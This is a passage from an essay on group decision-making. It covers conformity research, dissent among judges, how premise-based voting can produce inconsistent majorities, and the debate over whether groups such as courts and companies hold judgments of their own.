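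If three members who each have a 0.7 chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly vote privately and then all adopt the majority's answer, each member's accuracy rises from 0.7 to 0.784, while the group's stays at 0.784. A group that wants well-informed members should therefore let them see one another's answers, but if it wants an accurate vote, it should collect their answers before they do.

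### Pressure to agree

The psychologist Solomon Asch showed in the 1950s that people sometimes give an answer they can see is wrong. A participant sat with six to eight others, who were secretly working for Asch, and everyone said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth in length. On certain trials the others all gave the same wrong answer before the participant's turn. The 123 participants gave wrong answers on 36.8 per cent of these trials, which does not mean that a third of them always conformed.

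Smaller majorities have less influence, which matters for a bench of three, where a judge can face at most two opponents. In *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), Asch reported that participants gave the wrong answer 13.6 per cent of the time when two people contradicted them and 31.8 per cent of the time when three did. Majorities larger than three had little more effect.

The effect has also been found more recently. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with 210 students in Bern, each of whom sat with five people working for the researchers. On trials where those five gave a wrong answer, 33 per cent of the students' answers were also wrong, and this fell to 25 per cent when students were paid one Swiss franc for each correct answer. An earlier review of 44 replications also found an average error rate of 25 per cent.

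The students also answered five political questions. When the others said that trade unions should have more power, 72 per cent of the students agreed, compared with 29 per cent when the others said the unions should not. The average difference across the five questions was 38 percentage points. The researchers chose fairly general questions and suggest people might resist more on matters they had thought or cared about.

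Asch's design does not separate normative from informational influence, since participants might conform to fit in or because they suspect that seven other people can see better. Deutsch and Gerard therefore compared participants who answered face to face with others who answered anonymously. Anonymous participants conformed less, but still conformed. In a third version, groups competed for a prize for making the fewest errors, and their members conformed most. A common goal seems to have made people less willing to disagree, even though agreeing with a wrong answer hurt the group's chances.

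Later experiments on rewards had mixed results. In *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* (2019), individual rewards increased conformity and made groups less accurate, while shared rewards did the opposite. Franzen and Mader describe a 1996 experiment by Robert Baron and colleagues in which payment reduced conformity on easy questions and increased it on hard ones. That makes sense if payment makes people care more about being right, since other people's answers are a better guide when a question is hard. A chair therefore can't count on rewards for accuracy to produce independent votes.

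Mallinson and Hatemi (2018), in *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, tried to separate the effect of information from that of group pressure on a local political issue. Only 8 per cent of participants changed their minds after reading information that contradicted their opinion, but 38 per cent did after discussing the issue face to face for 30 to 45 minutes. The study had only 58 participants, and a discussion can supply new arguments as well as pressure.

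Judges have stronger reasons than students to disagree openly, but they too have reasons not to. In *Why (and When) Judges Dissent*, Lee Epstein, William Landes and Richard Posner (2011) describe "dissent aversion", a reluctance to dissent even from an opinion one disagrees with. Writing a dissent takes time, and it annoys colleagues, who then have to answer it. Using data from US federal appeal courts, they found that dissents are less common where caseloads are heavier, and more common where judges are further apart ideologically or the court has more members. Majority opinions were also longer when somebody dissented, which fits the idea that a dissent makes work for others.

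Harry Edwards, a federal appeal judge, gives a more favourable account of agreement in *The Effects of Collegiality on Judicial Decision Making* (2003). He thinks judges who respect one another listen to opposing arguments and change their minds for good reasons, while judges on a divided court stick to fixed positions. He has also estimated that the arguments on both sides are equally strong in only 5 to 15 per cent of the cases he hears, so a low rate of dissent may simply mean that most cases have a best answer. He admits that some scholars fear friendly judges join opinions to protect their relationships.

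The two accounts are hard to test against each other because a judge who was persuaded and a judge who went along without being persuaded cast the same vote. The caseload finding is the best evidence that some judges go along unpersuaded, since being busy is not a reason to think a colleague is right. If dissent is a burden, voting on every premise gives members more occasions to bear it, so a judge may let a doubtful premise pass and save a dissent for the verdict.

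### Premises that shift to fit a verdict

Even a judge sitting alone may adjust the premises to suit a conclusion. The psychologist Keith Holyoak and the legal scholar Dan Simon (1999) studied this in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*. Participants decided an invented case in which a software company sued an investor for libel over a message on an electronic bulletin board. The case raised separate questions, such as whether the message had caused the company's collapse and whether a bulletin board is more like a newspaper or a telephone.

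Participants had rated their agreement with similar statements before they saw the case, and a person's view on one question did little to predict their view on another. After they reached a verdict, their ratings had shifted so that nearly all of the ratings supported it, whichever side they had chosen. In later experiments, Simon and colleagues found that the shift begins before people commit to a verdict. As people start to favour a conclusion, the premises that support it come to seem stronger, so they evidently do not reach it just by adding up the premises.

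It is sometimes sensible to reason back from a conclusion. The board that learned of an accident had to give up its belief that the machine was safe or its belief that the operators were well trained, because the accident was new evidence. But a judge whose only grounds for finding liability are the contract and the breach learns nothing new about the contract by finding liability. If the judge then becomes surer of the contract, the same evidence has been counted twice.

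A group's verdict could change its members' judgments on the premises, as a member's own verdict can, but there seems to be no published experiment that tests this. Such an experiment would have to show members the group's running verdict on linked questions and measure whether their answers on the premises moved to fit it. Asch's participants answered questions with no logical link between them, and Holyoak and Simon's participants decided alone. The effect is therefore a reasonable inference from two bodies of research, and its size is unknown.

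In the contract case, this influence could change the verdict. Suppose the court takes a quick vote on liability before it discusses the issues, and finds for the defendant by two votes to one. Judge C, who had accepted both the contract and the breach, then reconsiders the breach, for which the evidence is weaker, and comes to doubt it. The court now votes on the premises and finds, by two votes to one each time, that there was a contract but no breach. The defendant is not liable, and the court's findings support the verdict. Had the court voted on the premises first, it would have held the defendant liable.

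C has not lied, so remedies for misreporting won't help. If members adjust their premises to fit the verdict they favour, some will accept every premise and others will reject several, which a chair might mistake for strategic voting. The majority votes will also conflict less often, because the votes on the premises have become indirect votes on the conclusion.

Discussion may not correct such shifts. Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996), in *Bias in Judgment*, reviewed research on whether groups are more or less biased than individuals and found no general pattern. Their own analysis suggests that the answer depends on factors such as group size, the strength of members' bias and, most of all, how the group turns individual views into a decision. If most members share a bias and the majority usually prevails, discussion is more likely to strengthen the bias than to remove it.

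### Safeguards and their limits

The best-supported safeguard is to have members privately write down their answer on each premise and hand it in before anyone speaks. Frey and van de Rijt argue that seeing others' votes improves a group's decision if members have first voted independently, and harms it if they have not. In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, participants who wrote down their own answer before hearing the others made far fewer errors.

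The same finding shows a drawback, since people who have committed themselves to an answer may stick to it after hearing a good argument against it. A private vote also can't remove earlier influence, such as that of a chair's briefing note. If the group votes again after discussion, it should keep both counts. If members can explain a change by a new fact or argument, that is a reason to trust the second count. If they can only say that most of the others disagreed, the first count is better evidence.

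Anonymity alone does not stop members from influencing one another. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* describes an experiment in which participants saw only an anonymous summary of the group's answers and then revised their own. They still influenced one another substantially, even on questions of pure logic. A secret ballot protects members from disapproval, but they can still copy a published running total.

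If members vote on the premises before the conclusion, there is no running tally on the verdict to sway their judgments of the premises. For the same reason, a group that uses Pettit's straw-vote procedure should take its provisional votes on the premises before the one on the result. But members can usually work out the verdict as the premises pass. For example, once the court has found that there was a contract, everyone knows that the vote on breach will decide the case. It is safer to collect written answers on all the premises at once. Members should still discuss linked premises together, as List recommends, because they may need to see how one bears on another. Changing the order of voting doesn't help with members who have privately reached a verdict before the meeting.

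Varying who speaks first stops the same person from leading every time, but it doesn't make copying less harmful. In the example with three equally competent members, the group is right 72 per cent of the time whoever begins. The order matters when members differ in competence. If one member has a competence of 0.9 and the others 0.7, and later speakers copy as before, the group is right 89 per cent of the time when the best member speaks first and 74 per cent when that member speaks last. Independent votes would give 87 per cent. Letting the expert begin is therefore slightly better than independent voting, provided the group has identified the right expert. If it has mistaken seniority for competence, it gives the most influence to a less competent member.

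A single dissenter can free others to say what they think. Asch found that when one other person in the room gave the correct answer, participants' errors fell to about a quarter of their usual level. A group can also assign someone to argue against the emerging view, but this works less well than real dissent. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that people thought more independently when they heard someone who really disagreed than when they heard someone playing the part, perhaps because they knew the critic did not mean it. So a chair should look first for a member whose private vote was in the minority and ask that person to speak early.

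The critic should challenge the premises one at a time. If the critic attacks only the verdict, members who want to keep it may become surer of every premise, including those they had doubted.

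## Whether the group has a view of its own

When people say that a court thinks a contract was valid, or that a company judges a danger to be serious, they may mean that most of the group's members think so. List and Pettit use the impossibility theorem to argue that some groups hold views of their own. Most of their critics accept the theorem but draw a different conclusion from it.

### From the theorem to group agents

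In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit claim that group agents exist over and above the people who make them up. LSE's *Now available* (2011), which announced the book, calls this account "entirely unmysterious". List and Pettit posit no force or spirit beyond the members and how they organise themselves.

List and Pettit borrow a test of agency from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that a system is an agent if the best way to predict what it does is to treat it as having beliefs and aims. For example, someone playing chess against a computer predicts its moves by asking what would help it win, not by studying its circuits. As Moen explains, they therefore expect an agent's beliefs to fit the evidence, its attitudes to fit one another, and its actions to fit its attitudes.

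Their argument then runs as follows:

1. An agent's judgments must be broadly consistent.
2. A group that answers linked questions can't guarantee consistent judgments by following the majority on each question.
3. A group that reliably keeps its judgments consistent must therefore be ready to adopt a judgment that most of its members reject.
4. So we can't generally work out what such a group thinks about a question from what its members think about that question.
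5. To explain or predict what the group does, we have to keep track of the group's own judgments.

List and Pettit don't think every collection of people has a view of its own. They deny that a market or an electorate holds attitudes, because the behaviour of individual investors and voters explains everything that happens there.

Step 4 holds only generally, and there are two kinds of exception. A group whose members' views line up along one dimension never has to overrule a majority. A court in which every judge can veto a finding of a contract, a breach or liability sometimes does overrule majorities, but anyone can still work out its view of liability from the judges' votes on liability alone. Step 4 is unavoidable only if the group refuses to let one member block a finding, or if its questions are so closely linked that any rule for settling each question from the votes on that question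 alone makes one member a dictator.

### The same votes on liability, two different verdicts

Two versions of the contract case illustrate step 4. The court uses the premise-based procedure in both, and only Judge B's reasons differ.

| | Liable? (both cases) | Case 1: contract? | Case 1: breach? | Case 2: contract? | Case 2: breach? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge A | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
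| Judge B | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Judge C | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | No, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 3–0 | No, 2–1 |

In Case 1, the court finds a contract and a breach, so it holds the defendant liable. In Case 2, it finds a contract but no breach, so the defendant wins. In both cases, Judges A and B think the defendant is not liable, and Judge C thinks the defendant is. Someone who knew only those three opinions could not tell which verdict the court reached.

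Judges A and B can each have three sets of reasons for finding no liability, and the court holds the defendant liable in two of the nine combinations. Even a unanimous vote may not determine the group's decision. In the workplace example, each employee can oppose the pay sacrifice for any of seven sets of reasons, so there are 343 ways for all three to oppose it. In six of those, the company makes the sacrifice anyway.

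The court's verdict still depends on the judges. If each judge keeps the same view of the contract and the breach, and the court keeps its procedure, the verdict can't change. Philosophers say that one set of facts *supervenes* on another when the first can't differ unless the second does. In *Group agency and supervenience* (2006), List and Pettit argue that a group's judgments supervene on its members' judgments "set-wise" rather than "proposition-wise". A group's judgment on a question depends on the members' whole sets of judgments, and their answers to that question alone may not determine it.

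The members' judgments don't fully determine the group's judgment, because the procedure also matters. The judges in Case 1 would have found for the defendant if they had voted directly on the verdict. List and Pettit accept that two groups with identical members can form different judgments. Under Pettit's straw-vote procedure, even the members' judgments and the procedure together don't settle the group's judgment. In his example, a political party has to drop one of its three conflicting promises, and the result depends on which promise each member cares about most, which isn't on the agenda.

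Critics often use the premise-based procedure as their example, but List and Pettit said in their 2012 reply that they don't recommend it as the default, and their argument doesn't need it. The group's judgment on a question can also differ from the majority vote on it under other procedures. In the committee of seven that uses the usual distance-based rule, four members accept *p*, but the committee rejects it because of how its members voted on the other propositions.

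According to the review of *Group Agency* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, the book's main philosophical interest lies in a tension between two of its claims. List and Pettit hold that group agents are real and irreducible, but also that every explanation of the social world must be in terms of individuals and their properties. They try to reconcile these claims by saying that a group's attitudes are "not readily reducible" to its members' attitudes. Their position then depends heavily on what counts as "readily". The verdict of a three-judge court can be reduced in one sentence: the court holds the defendant liable because two judges accepted that there was a contract, two accepted that it was breached, and the court applies the law to its findings. Nobody could carry out such a reduction for a company with many departments and decades of records. List and Pettit's case is therefore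 most convincing for large, old organisations, although the examples that illustrate it usually have three members.

### Whether a group has to be rational

Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, reconstructs the book's argument and finds an unstated assumption. On his reading, the theorem, together with the way people talk about groups, shows that the decisions we ascribe to groups can't all both be rational and follow from members' attitudes by a rule. List and Pettit conclude that some of them don't follow by any rule. That conclusion assumes we could recognise a group's decision without a rule connecting it to the members' votes, and Flanagan thinks we can't.

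His reason concerns how we learn what anyone thinks. A prime minister knows what she has decided and can tell her press secretary, so the public can find out without knowing anything about her brain. A group can't speak for itself, so it has no such knowledge to pass on, and its chair can only tell us how the members voted and how the group counts votes. So every group decision that we can recognise follows from a rule, and some of those decisions must be irrational.

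Flanagan cites the *Tidewater* case as evidence that people ascribe a decision to a court even when its reasons don't support the decision, though they would hesitate to do so with a person. Everyone agreed that the Supreme Court had upheld the Act, although a majority of the justices rejected each of the two grounds for doing so. Flanagan concludes that a group decision has to meet only a thin standard of rationality. For instance, majority preferences must not run in a circle, because then we don't know what to say the group has decided.

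Pettit has an answer to the point about testimony. In a 2014 essay quoted in *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency*, he argues that authorised spokespersons don't just report a group's attitudes but also commit the group, so they can't later claim to have "gotten the group mind wrong". If the employees' company signs an order for safety equipment, the supplier knows what the company intends without knowing how anyone voted. Flanagan could reply that the supplier also relies on the rule that a signed order counts as the company's decision. But that rule doesn't mention the members' attitudes, so it doesn't show that the company's intention follows from them.

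Flanagan's argument also depends on a demanding idea of rationality. A court that votes on independent premises follows a rule, and its findings always support its verdict. He thinks such a court is consistent but not rational, because it resolves conflicts between the judges' votes mechanically, without reflecting on them. Yet the judges may have thought hard about such conflicts when they adopted the procedure. Similarly, a person who decides in advance to keep a promise whatever the temptation isn't irrational for keeping it without further thought.

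His claim about how people talk is harder to answer. The economist Robert Sugden titled his 2012 review of the book *Must Group Agents Be Rational?*, which is the underlying question, and noted that judgment aggregation is central to List and Pettit's analysis. If group agents need not be rational, designers can still use the theorem to learn which procedures can produce contradictions, but we can no longer use it to determine which groups are agents.

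Ludwig denies that groups literally have attitudes. When a board votes to close a factory, he holds that the closing is a single event and every board member is an agent of it. Because each member already intended to support the majority's choice, after the vote they all intend to close the factory, and we don't need to attribute a further intention to the board itself. On his view, talk of what an institution intends is only an analogy. Ludwig adds that a committee's mind "can really be quite empty except for a handful of thoughts", whereas we expect a person who holds one belief to hold many others that fit with it.

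Ludwig's account fits a committee that meets once better than a court with two centuries of precedents. He can reply that precedents are only a record of past decisions, and that the people who consult them do all the thinking. On his view, conflicting majorities show only that counting votes doesn't always give a group coherent reasons.

### Whether explanations need the group

Pettit's claim that groups have minds of their own depends on both a gap between the group's judgments and its members' and a reason to take the group's judgments seriously. Roth (2014), in *Indispensability, the discursive dilemma, and groups with minds of their own*, distinguishes two reasons that Pettit might give.

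The first argument is that our best explanations of social life require group minds. Roth thinks this is weak support, because many social theories don't rely on them. Physicists may have to believe in a particle if a well-established theory without serious rivals requires it, but no theory of political parties or companies has that standing. People who already find group minds implausible can reasonably choose a theory without them.

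The other is practical. Members who want their party to achieve something find that they must keep its positions consistent, whatever social scientists say. Roth thinks this fits Pettit's examples better, but it creates a problem. In one of Roth's own examples, three colleagues vote that a train is safe enough, quick enough and scenic enough, and so decide to take it, although each thinks on balance that they shouldn't. When they board, each acts against their own judgment. If that is irrational, it is odd to defend the practice by appealing to what a rational member would see reason to do.

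Each colleague may instead also intend to go along with whatever the group concludes. Boarding the train is then rational for each of them. But their intentions also explain what the group does, so the group is less distinct from its members. Roth concludes that the practical argument works only by weakening the case for a separate group mind.

One can defend Pettit by looking at what the members intend. If a member intends to do whatever the group concludes, we can't tell what that member will do until the group has reached a conclusion. To predict that Employee A will help install equipment that A considers useless, we need to know what the company decided. But we could replace "the company decided" with a longer statement about who voted for which premise and what everyone had agreed to do with the results. The shorter statement is more convenient and stays true under different patterns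 of votes, though in a small group the longer one leaves nothing out.

On Gilbert's account of joint commitment, a group's belief rests on each member's commitment to uphold it, an attitude weaker than personal belief. So a group can judge something that its members privately doubt, though its judgment still depends on their attitudes.

Moen objects that treating a group as an agent can hide what is happening inside it. His example is the party that denies global warming although all its members believe in it. Dennett allows us to ascribe a false belief to an agent if we can explain the mistake, for instance because the evidence was misleading or expensive to collect. Here the evidence was plain and every member had it. Moen argues that only the members' strategy explains the denial, so to understand it we have to stop treating the party as an agent.

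Treating the party as an agent does provide one unflattering explanation of why it denies global warming. People sometimes deny a fact because accepting it would commit them to something they don't want, and the participants in Holyoak and Simon's experiment adjusted their views of the issues to suit the verdict they favoured. An observer who thought the party reasoned this way would correctly predict its denial. But the observer would miss that the members don't believe the denial, which matters a great deal if, say, the policy changes and they no longer have a reason to lie.

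Moen also argues that the procedure makes no difference once members vote strategically. In his example, the group can vote on the premises, vote on the conclusion and adjust its findings to fit, or look for the nearest consistent judgment set. Under each procedure, it rejects the conclusion if its members all care about the conclusion and accepts it if they all care about the premises.

He assumes there that the members care about the same kind of thing. In a mixed group, the procedure can still decide the case. Suppose the court in Case 1 votes on the verdict, finds for the defendant, and drops its finding that there was a contract.

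| | A and B care only about the verdict | A and B care only about the findings | A cares about the findings, B about the verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Court votes on the premises | Not liable | Liable | Not liable |
| Court votes on the verdict and adjusts its findings | Not liable | Liable | Liable |

In the last column, if the court votes on the premises, A votes honestly and B denies the breach, so the defendant wins. If the court votes on the verdict, A votes "liable" to save the finding that there was a contract, and the defendant loses. Strategic voting therefore reduces the procedure's influence on the outcome but doesn't always remove it.

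Moen thinks that deliberation doesn't show that a group has a view of its own. When members discuss a conflict in the group's judgments and vote again, as in the straw-vote procedure, List and Pettit see parts of a single mind reflecting on its own attitudes, while Moen sees individuals bargaining and thinks that ordinary theories of individual choice already explain the outcome. But he accepts that if members valued honest voting for its own sake, the procedure would determine the group's judgments and we would have reason to treat the group as an agent. His disagreement with List and Pettit is therefore largely an empirical one about how often members vote honestly.

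### How later courts cite conflicting decisions

*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* tests the idea with evidence from the US Supreme Court. Judges must decide what earlier decisions stand for, so their citations may show whether they think of the Court as a reasoner with a coherent view or as nine people who voted.

The test uses the kind of dilemma the researchers searched for, in which a majority of the justices agree on a reason for the outcome but disagree about the grounds for that reason. The retrial case would be an example if the judges had expressed their views slightly differently. Two of the three could agree that the trial was unfair, one because of inadmissible evidence and the other because of a forced confession. A majority would then accept that the trial was unfair, but only one judge would accept each of the grounds for it.

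The researchers reason that if the Court has a mind of its own, later judges should give the shared reason and the premises behind it equal authority, since a rational agent's conclusions rest on its premises. If the Court is only its members, later judges should give more authority to the reason that a majority accepted. The researchers expected the second result. They thought the comparison with the premise in the plurality opinion mattered most, because that opinion announces the Court's judgment and comes closest to representing the Court's view.

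The researchers dropped two of their 16 decisions, from 2020 and 2021, because their database didn't yet include the later cases citing those decisions. A language model, GPT-5, classified each citation of the remaining 14 as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers ignored the neutral citations and gave the majority's reason and each premise a score that rises with the balance of positive over negative citations. They then compared the scores within each decision.

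| Majority's reason compared with | Scored higher | Scored lower | Tied | Median difference | Chance of a result at least this strong if there were no real difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Premise in the plurality opinion | 9 cases | 3 cases | 2 cases | 0.034 | 0.039 |
| Premise in the concurring opinion | 11 cases | 2 cases | 1 case | 0.030 | 0.009 |

The probabilities here come from the study's table. The study's text gives slightly different ones, 0.036 and 0.010. After a correction for two comparisons, the smaller figure becomes 0.017 in the table and 0.019 in the text. The mismatch is harmless because the table's figures match an exact calculation of the test and the text's match a common approximation to it.

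The joint result, that the majority's reason tends to score higher than both premises, is less secure. A test that counted only which score was higher in each case gave a p-value of 0.073, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Counting ties against the hypothesis raised it to 0.212. The majority's reason scored higher than both premises in only 7 of the 14 cases. The researchers call the joint evidence suggestive but not conclusive.

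The differences are also small. If a positive citation counts as +1 and a negative one as −1, a difference of 0.034 means the share of positive citations differs by less than two percentage points. Individual cases vary much more. The majority's reason beat the plurality's premise by 0.124 in *NLRB v. Wyman-Gordon*, its best result, and trailed it by 0.200 in *Shady Grove v. Allstate*, its worst. The researchers do not report checking GPT-5's classifications by hand, and a few misread citations could matter when the differences are this small.

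Even a larger and cleaner result could have other explanations. The researchers write that the holdings they compare differ systematically only in how many justices supported them. But a shared reason is also closer to the outcome than the premises behind it, and later judges may cite such reasons more favourably even when the same five justices accepted the premises too. Comparing these 14 decisions with others in which one majority signed the whole opinion would test this.

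American judges also have a professional reason to count votes. The researchers quote Justice William Brennan's remark that the first rule of the Court is "to be able to count to five". A trial judge who gives less weight to a premise that only four justices accepted may be applying a convention about which statements bind lower courts, whether or not the judge thinks groups have minds.

List and Pettit also do not clearly predict that later judges will give the holdings equal weight. They think a group becomes an agent by resolving conflicts among its judgments. In these decisions the justices left the conflict unresolved, so one would expect later judges not to treat the Court as having a coherent set of reasons. The results fit Flanagan's view that people ascribe decisions to courts without ascribing coherent reasons to them. They provide little evidence about a company or a party that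 revises its positions until they are consistent. A better test would be to follow such groups and see whether outsiders treat a position as the group's own when most of its members opposed it.

### Whether a group can be to blame

The dispute matters partly because of blame. If a group can reach a decision that none of its members supports, the blame its members deserve may add up to less than the decision deserves. Some philosophers conclude that the group itself must bear the rest. Flanagan thinks that if the argument for irreducible group attitudes fails, we lose one reason for holding groups morally responsible.

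Responsibility may also require free will. In *Do group agents have free will?* (2023), List notes that philosophers have rarely discussed in depth whether groups have it. The most extensive defence of corporate free will that he knows of, by Kendy Hess, relies on the conditions that an agent must respond to reasons and must act from its own motives. A company that voted on premises could meet the first condition, since it would change its decision if someone convinced it that the danger wasn't serious. List and Pettit disagree with Ludwig and Moen about whether the company's motives are its own or only its members'.

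If the pay sacrifice turns out to be a disaster, the two employees who voted for each premise can be held responsible for that premise. Perhaps each vote was reasonable on the evidence, and no employee would have defended the decision as a whole. The employees can still be held responsible for choosing a procedure that could overrule all of them, and for not meeting again when they saw the result. That leaves little for which only the company is responsible, as long as the people who chose the procedure are still members. If they have all left, and new employees have inherited the procedure and the decision, it becomes much harder to find a person to blame.
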